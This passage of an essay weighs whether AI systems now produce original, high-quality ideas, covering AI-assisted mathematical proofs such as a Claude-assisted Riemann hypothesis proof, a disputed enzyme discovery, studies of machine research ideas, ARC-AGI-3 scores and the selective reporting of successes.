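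OpenAI included Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. A person still has to check the others by reading the manuscripts. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said one result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of that medal had meanwhile published an open letter attacking the AI industry's rush to solve mathematical problems. They warned that this rush threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics. They could hold this view and still accept that the proofs are original.

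On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

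### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous open problem in mathematics concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Below one trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the standard formula for estimating the number misses by only about 38,000. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis in 1859 that, in effect, limits how large such errors can ever be. If it is true, the error for numbers up to x is less than

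√x × ln(x) / 8π

for every x above 2,657. For one trillion, this comes to about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. He released no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking four things:

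1. The hypothesis as written in Lean's shared library is the real one, which experts had already vetted.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof passes several checking programs that different people wrote in different programming languages.

The central idea has a simple ancestor. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20, and

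184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19.

Every prime between 10 and 20 divides this number, so their product can't exceed it. The same argument works for any n, which limits how many primes there can be between n and 2n. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev used similar reasoning in the 1850s, but it gives only a crude limit.

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a much sharper version for a related problem about curves. He constructed a function that equals zero many times over at each point he wanted to count. If it vanishes m times at each of N points, and can vanish at most D times in total, then

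N ≤ D / m,

and a larger m gives a better limit. Nobody knew how to get the same repeated effect with whole numbers. The new proof gets it by linking a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge had steered the work towards this kind of argument, and it was Claude that suggested a chain of about √X links for primes up to X. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on the proof's simplification, describes the core as objects so highly divisible that this conflicts with a limit on their size.

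The American mathematician Terence Tao said in March that the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to supply a connection. People don't yet understand it well enough to tell whether it also contains a new type of mathematics, but they have started to study it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version with only 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version with several programs and found no errors. He has also written an incomplete account of the proof's ideas in ordinary mathematical language.

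Specialists had not expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That is 3.3 bits of surprise, about as much as the olympiad gold medal was for specialists in 2022. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof on the same day as Alpöge. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, and his former supervisor found it credible. If it holds up, a person could also have proved the hypothesis without AI.

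### An enzyme and two research projects

Scientific claims are harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the Copenhagen account is right, Claude did not originate the idea that the system exists. It might still have contributed something, such as a correct guess about what the enzymes do, but establishing that would require comparing what the researchers had told it with its answers. "Helped discover" can mean anything from having the central idea to tidying up a table. People can check a mathematical proof while they argue about who deserves credit, but a discovery in biology also needs laboratory work, which people usually do.

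In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents completed all of the engineering by themselves, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting studies. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

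Two case studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge someone else's attempt at their question harshly. But the pattern is plausible, because an agent can check whether its code runs or whether Lean accepts its proof, but gets no such signal about whether an experiment answers the question or whether the result matters.

### Ideas before and after the work

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared human and machine ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited 49 language researchers to write proposals and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce proposals on the same topics. They put all the proposals into the same style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine researchers then scored the proposals, and the machine's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

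The human writers may have held back their best ideas. On average, they ranked their proposals only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The machine's ideas were repetitive. Of the 4,000 it generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, and the study used a few that had scored well in an automatic ranking.

In a 2025 follow-up, the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned proposals, spending over 100 hours on each. Other researchers reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell for both human and machine ideas, but the machine's fell further on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The machine's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

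Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the experiment, and they can easily imagine it working. The model seems to have been better at sounding original than at choosing ideas that would succeed. Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model, so the gap may be smaller now. They still give good reason to distrust any study in which judges only read the ideas, whether people or machines wrote them.

Machine ideas also tend to resemble one another. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with help more creative on average, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were more alike, and a writer's idea is less original if the program gives the same one to other writers.

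### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar. It consists of simple interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

The best of the leading models scored 0.5% around the time of release. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the model each screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can consult. It scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, which uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

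The foundation sensibly treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, since they used the same harness. Judging by the higher figure, though, the model seems able to work out most of the games it failed if it can keep track of what it has already learned. The lower score is the better measure of what the model can do by itself, but the higher one is relevant to what a complete system can do.

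Solving these games requires ideas that are new to the player, like the child's rule about odd numbers, so the scores are evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what they have read. They don't show that models can think of something nobody has thought of before, because the designers already knew every solution.

### Recombination and borrowing

Critics often say that a language model only recombines its training data. Much of the mathematics fits this description. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten said that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture used old number theory.

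But most human mathematics also fits that description. Boden counted combination as a form of creativity, and there are far too many possible combinations for anyone to find a useful one by luck. A set of 10,000 techniques contains about 50 million pairs, almost all of them useless for any given problem. The objection is stronger as a claim that models don't change the rules. None of these results has yet given mathematicians a new kind of object or question comparable to non-Euclidean geometry, though mathematicians took decades to appreciate that one.

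An accusation of copying is more serious. Before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations and had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating. Buckmaster asked whether the system had drawn on their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of that work before publication, and said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. Outsiders can't check this. Copying would make that one proof less original, but it can't explain hundreds of results in other areas.

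### Who chose the problem

People also chose the problems. Erdős and the Clay Mathematics Institute picked theirs long before these models existed, and finding a good question is often a large part of a discovery. This point is close to Lovelace's objection that a machine only does what we order it to do.

The human contribution varies. In the Riemann case, Alpöge contributed a great deal by choosing the approach and guiding Claude to a simpler problem that resembled the real one, although he says that Claude "far outpaced" him after that. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reprints a news report, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In OpenAI's October release, most results needed only a prompt stating the problem. Mathematicians give a student full credit for solving a problem her supervisor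 suggested, though not for posing it, and it would be odd to apply a stricter rule to machines. There is much less evidence that models can pose problems that mathematicians consider important.

### Failures that nobody sees

Companies announce successes and say little about failures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a typical open problem. If its developer tries it on 4,000 problems, it should solve about 40, and anyone who hears only about those will think the model is far more capable than it is.

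A valid new proof is still valid and new if the model's failures go unreported, but those failures matter for judging how often the model has good ideas and how much computing each one takes. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result. In October OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried and estimates of the computing used. This was a real improvement, but the figures come from the company and cover only that release.

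Epoch AI's benchmark avoids selective reporting by fixing the questions and the budget beforehand and reporting every failure. The success rate on it was 3%, while OpenAI's release suggests a rate nearer 9%. The figures are compatible because they come from different models and problems, and OpenAI's model didn't have to write everything in Lean. Both imply that a model fails to solve most of the open problems it tries.

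In mathematics these failures cost only money, and very little of it, because Lean can reject bad proofs. A drug company with 4,000 untested ideas for new drugs would have to pay for experiments to test them, so a success rate that is excellent in mathematics could ruin it.

### What high quality requires

A high-quality idea has to be correct, or at least work when tried, and has to matter to people who know the field. Many would add that it should help them understand something. Until recently, mathematicians hardly needed to separate these requirements, because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning.

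The Riemann proof met the first two before anyone understood it. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. He defended Alpöge for releasing it. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo, called it outrageous to release a proof one doesn't fully understand. Few people doubted that the hypothesis was true, and James Maynard of Oxford said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true. As of early December, the Clay institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, whose rules predate such systems, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

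Even so, machines have met a demanding standard in pure mathematics. They have contributed central ideas to results that are new, checked and important, and in some cases a person did little more than state the problem. Machines may also have met the standard in theoretical computer science. OpenAI's October results include a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve certain problems, and experts can now examine the text. Machines met the standard in Go years ago, if a move can count as an idea.

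Experimental science has no equally clear case. The enzyme claim comes closest, but its originality is disputed. In machine learning research, systems showed strong engineering but weak judgement in the few studies that followed ideas through to a finished project. Nobody can run a check on fiction or philosophy, and a work's standing depends on what readers still think of it years later. No machine-written novel or philosophical argument is old enough yet to be judged that way.
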